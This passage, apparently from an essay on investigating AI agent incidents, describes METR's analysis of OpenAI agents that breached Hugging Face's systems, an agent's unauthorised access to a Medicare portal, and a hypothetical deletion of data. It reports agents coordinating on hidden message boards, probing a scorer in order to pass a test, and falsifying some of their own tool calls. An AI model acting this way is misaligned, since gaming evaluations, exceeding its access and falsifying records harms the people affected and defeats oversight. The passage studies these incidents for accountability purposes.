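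METR's account also depended on which transcripts it received, and it changed substantially as the data improved. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion, and later nearly 1,200 selected by searching for use of the message board. A sample chosen for signs of an attack is likely to leave out agents that only helped organise it.

The finding about motive also changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Many were confident that an honest solution was impossible.

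The agents' belief about the scorer was false, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. An investigator who had studied only the real scorer would have been baffled by the agents' behaviour. The agents' messages and reasoning explained it by showing what they had assumed.

METR was less confident in this account than in its understanding of simpler incidents. It gave several reasons:

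- The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.
- They ran on a model that had itself taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that they lied but doubted that it would have noticed.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small tests, but a subtler falsification could have escaped it.

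Nobody could rerun the agents' decisions to test what they would have done under different conditions either, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that every important removal was marked. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks fully investigating such root causes could take weeks or months.

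### How late an investigation can start

OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the compromise the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

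Another case from the same summer took much longer to detect. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. The access was discovered in August, at least 44 days later, and the government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the event. A firm that kept its transcripts for 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

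### Cause and responsibility

A complete technical explanation doesn't determine who should answer for the result. In the Hugging Face case, the actions of about 700 agents explain how the attack unfolded, but people also had chances to prevent it. OpenAI's report traces the agents' unauthorised message boards back to May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using one, and the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. After a related outage in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't recognise how significant the board was. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes them as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

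Whether the advice of 27 June was reasonable depends on what the staff knew that day, what the rules required of them and whether they had the authority to stop the run. A reviewer can't learn any of this from the agents' transcripts. A firm therefore needs to record people's decisions too, at least when someone receives an alert and decides to let a run continue.

In the migration, several people could have prevented the loss:

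| Person | What they could have done | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the other team | Announced the new backup schedule | That an agent depended on it |
| Data manager | Refused the deletion | That the agent was relying on a backup |
| Engineer who built the harness | Required a fresh check before each deletion | That the schedule would change that week |

People usually hold someone responsible only if that person could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, of the danger. Nobody in the table knew of the danger. The auditor can reconstruct every event and still find no one who had both the relevant information and the power to use it. Blaming the agent doesn't help the firm, since the agent can't compensate a customer or be held to a duty.

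Someone may still be responsible. The engineer couldn't have predicted Tuesday's change, but anyone who lets an agent delete customer records should expect some of its information to go out of date. On that view, the missing check was the fault of the engineer or whoever approved the design. The firm has to answer to its customers whichever employee made the mistake.

The question is easier to settle if the firm assigns duties before the run. For example, it could make the engineer responsible for checks before irreversible actions and require the backup team to notify everyone on a list of dependent projects. The auditor could then compare each person's conduct with their written duties. Without written duties, she would have to decide what each person should have known when she already knows the outcome.

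### Do agents leave more evidence than people?

The Hugging Face case supports the view that agents are easier to investigate than human teams. If 1,200 people had coordinated an attack over several days, they would have done much of the coordinating in conversation, and few would have written down their thoughts as they worked. The agents had to coordinate in writing, and METR could read nearly all of their messages along with their raw reasoning. An auditor can also rerun an agent's saved decision 20 times, which is impossible with a person.

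But written reasoning may omit what drove a choice, and the agents in this case falsified some of their own records. There was also so much evidence that the investigators had to rely on an analysis they couldn't fully check. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning, but an ordinary customer of a closed model receives at most a summary. When people made the decision, an investigator can also ask them about things they never wrote down. People can misremember and sometimes lie, but the investigator can interview them separately and compare their accounts.

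The view is largely right about what happened and when, if the firm kept the records, but it is weaker about reasons. If a human administrator had deleted the orders table, the firm might have only a support ticket and one line in the server's log. But the auditor could ask him whether he had thought about the backups, and he might remember that he had checked them on Monday and hadn't looked again. She can learn more about the agent's decision than about his if she has full records, but less if she has only the plain tool log.
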